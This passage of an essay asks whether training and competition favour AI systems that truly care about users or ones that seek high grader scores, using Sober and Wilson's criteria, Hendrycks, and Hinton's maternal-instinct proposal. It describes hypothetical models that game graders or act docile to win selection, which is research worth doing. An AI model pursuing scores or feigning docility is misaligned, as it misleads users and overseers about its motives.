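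Developers would also ruin the tests by training on them. If they rewarded the assistant for telling unwelcome truths in these situations, the score-seeker would have a reason to tell them too. *From personas to intentions* warns that training may improve a model's results on such tests without changing its motives. It says that most existing methods describe how models behave in familiar situations and don't look for evidence that could distinguish between rival accounts of their motives.

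Unlike people who study parents, researchers who study a model can examine and change every number inside it. Suppose they found the part that represents the score an answer is likely to get, and could switch it off without damaging anything else. If the assistant still worked out what its users needed and provided it, a desire for high scores could hardly be its only motive. This test would be much more precise than using drugs to block dopamine in mother rats.

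### Would competition favour selfish systems?

Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems in addition to the selection that happens in training, because they vary and compete, and some will last longer and spread more widely than others. He predicted that companies and armed forces under pressure from rivals will adopt systems that replace human workers, deceive others and gain power. He added that selfish species typically have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species, and he expected the same of AI systems in their dealings with people. To counteract this, he suggested carefully designing AI systems' motives, restricting what they can do, and setting up institutions that encourage cooperation.

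Suppose an assistant sincerely wants its users to do well, and grateful users recommend it to their friends. Like a mother who loves her baby, it is a psychological altruist but not an evolutionary one, because its kindness helps it to spread. Hendrycks's argument gives us a reason to expect kindness to decline where it makes a system less competitive, but it doesn't show that successful systems will have selfish motives.

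The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that the evolution of AI has so far been more like the domestication of dogs than the evolution of wolves. People decide which systems to develop and copy, and they can choose docile ones. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition must produce selfish systems. But dog breeders judge dogs by the behaviour they see, and it is hard to imagine a dog behaving gently for years because it has worked out what breeders like. An AI system might do that, so selection by people could favour docile behaviour without favouring a docile motive.

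*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) mathematically models selection by people. Humans keep some members of a lineage, which might be all the copies of a deployed AI model, and discard others. The copies all follow the same policy and face the same state at the same time, though they may act differently. If every copy takes an action that goes unrewarded in that state, the lineage leaves no copies.

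Suppose humans reward copies of an artificial agent for finishing a task on 80 per cent of occasions and for stopping to ask a question on the other 20 per cent. The copies can't tell which occasion they are facing, and only those that take the rewarded action survive. A lineage that always finishes the task dies out the first time humans reward asking instead. If a fraction *f* of the copies finish the task, the lineage's long-run growth depends on 0.8 × ln(*f*) + 0.2 × ln(1 − *f*), which is greatest when *f* is 0.8. The lineage therefore grows fastest when its copies take each action as often as humans reward it, whether or not humans are right to reward it. The calculation is the same whether the copies care about people or only about being kept.

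Kinship could lead selection among AI systems to favor different traits. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding simulated agents for every related genotype that is alive, weighted by its genetic similarity to their own. An agent would receive 0.5 if another agent that shared half its genes survived. The simplest version counts each genotype once, however many agents carry it, while another counts every living agent.

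Copies of a language model are identical, so if kin selection applied to them, their relatedness would be 1. By Hamilton's rule, selection would then favour helping another copy whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost. Humans share none of the model's "genes", so kinship gives no reason to expect any concern for other copies to extend to us.

### Could developers build in a maternal instinct?

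At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI systems. He expects them to become more intelligent than people. The only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He thought that if AI systems cared about us as mothers care about their babies, they would not want to get rid of us. He said he didn't know how to build in such instincts technically.

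Fei-Fei Li, another AI researcher who spoke at the conference, disagreed with this framing. She called for AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to make their own choices. Her objection would apply even to an artificial mother with a sincere ultimate desire for people's welfare, because such a desire doesn't guarantee respect for their decisions. A mother who wants her baby to be well takes scissors away from him however much he protests, and few adults would want an AI system to treat them like that.

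Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, was more sympathetic. He called the proposal a simplified version of his own, which is to design AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within built-in limits such as empathy and deference to humans. He compared these limits to the instincts that evolution gave animals.

The effect of a maternal instinct in an AI system would depend on what kind of motive it is. If it were only a desire for the crying to stop, the system might be satisfied once people stopped complaining, and a very capable one could stop the complaints without improving anyone's life. A maternal motive can also be temporary, like the mother rats' preference for pups over cocaine.

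LeCun's comparison with instincts also leaves a technical problem, because nobody knows how to write concern for people directly into a large neural network the way one can write a limit into an ordinary program. Developers would currently have to rely on training to produce that concern, and they would have only indirect evidence that the training had worked.

### Do Sober and Wilson's criteria still apply?

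Sober and Wilson's three criteria, availability, reliability and efficiency, each work differently when training replaces natural selection.

Availability is less of an obstacle for language models than for evolving organisms. Natural selection could turn hedonists into pluralists only if the right mutation occurred and survived. A language model has learned from many descriptions of people who care about one another before anyone scores its answers. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps that improve its results. It does not depend on a lucky mutation, but it can strengthen a concern for users only if that concern already has some effect on the model's answers.

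But human writing is also full of flatterers, ambitious employees and machines that deceive their makers. A model can learn their motives too, so the availability of altruistic motives in the text doesn't favour altruism in particular. Developers can try to make altruism more likely by training a model on text about the character they want it to have. In the discussion of Mallen and Shlegeris's post, one participant said that existing methods of directly shaping motives rely more on natural text than on abstract reward. Someone replied that this is only partly true, since much of the training developers use to align models is reinforcement learning.

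A model of a given size uses about the same amount of electricity to produce each word whatever its motive, and gradient descent doesn't itself favour models that use less energy. Schulz's argument about the effort of working out one's own advantage applies better to artificial agents than arguments about saving energy do. If developers penalise long reasoning, a model that thinks only about what the user needs may have an advantage over one that also has to think about the grader. A model that helps out of habit, without thinking about either, might have a larger advantage.

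The analogy is weakest on reliability. Natural selection favoured parents whose children survived, so a desire for the child's welfare aimed fairly directly at what selection favoured. Training favours answers that score well, so by Sober and Wilson's reasoning, the direct motive for a model in training is a desire for high scores, and concern for the user is the indirect one.

A made-up example shows when this matters. Suppose that the best answer for the user scores highest on 950 of 1,000 tasks, and a worse answer scores highest on the other 50. An assistant that cares about the user, and always finds and gives the best answer for them, gets 950 top scores. A score-seeker that correctly predicts which answer will score highest 97 per cent of the time gets 970, so training favours it. If it predicts correctly only 93 per cent of the time, it gets 930, and training favours the assistant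 that cares about the user.

As models become better at predicting graders, flawed grading will increasingly favour the score-seeker. If graders always preferred the best answer for the user, the first assistant would get all 1,000 top scores. The score-seeker could match it but never beat it, and would fall behind whenever it misjudged the grader. Sober and Wilson's argument would then apply to models much as it does to parents. How far it applies to real models depends on how often their graders mistake what pleases the user for what is good for the user.
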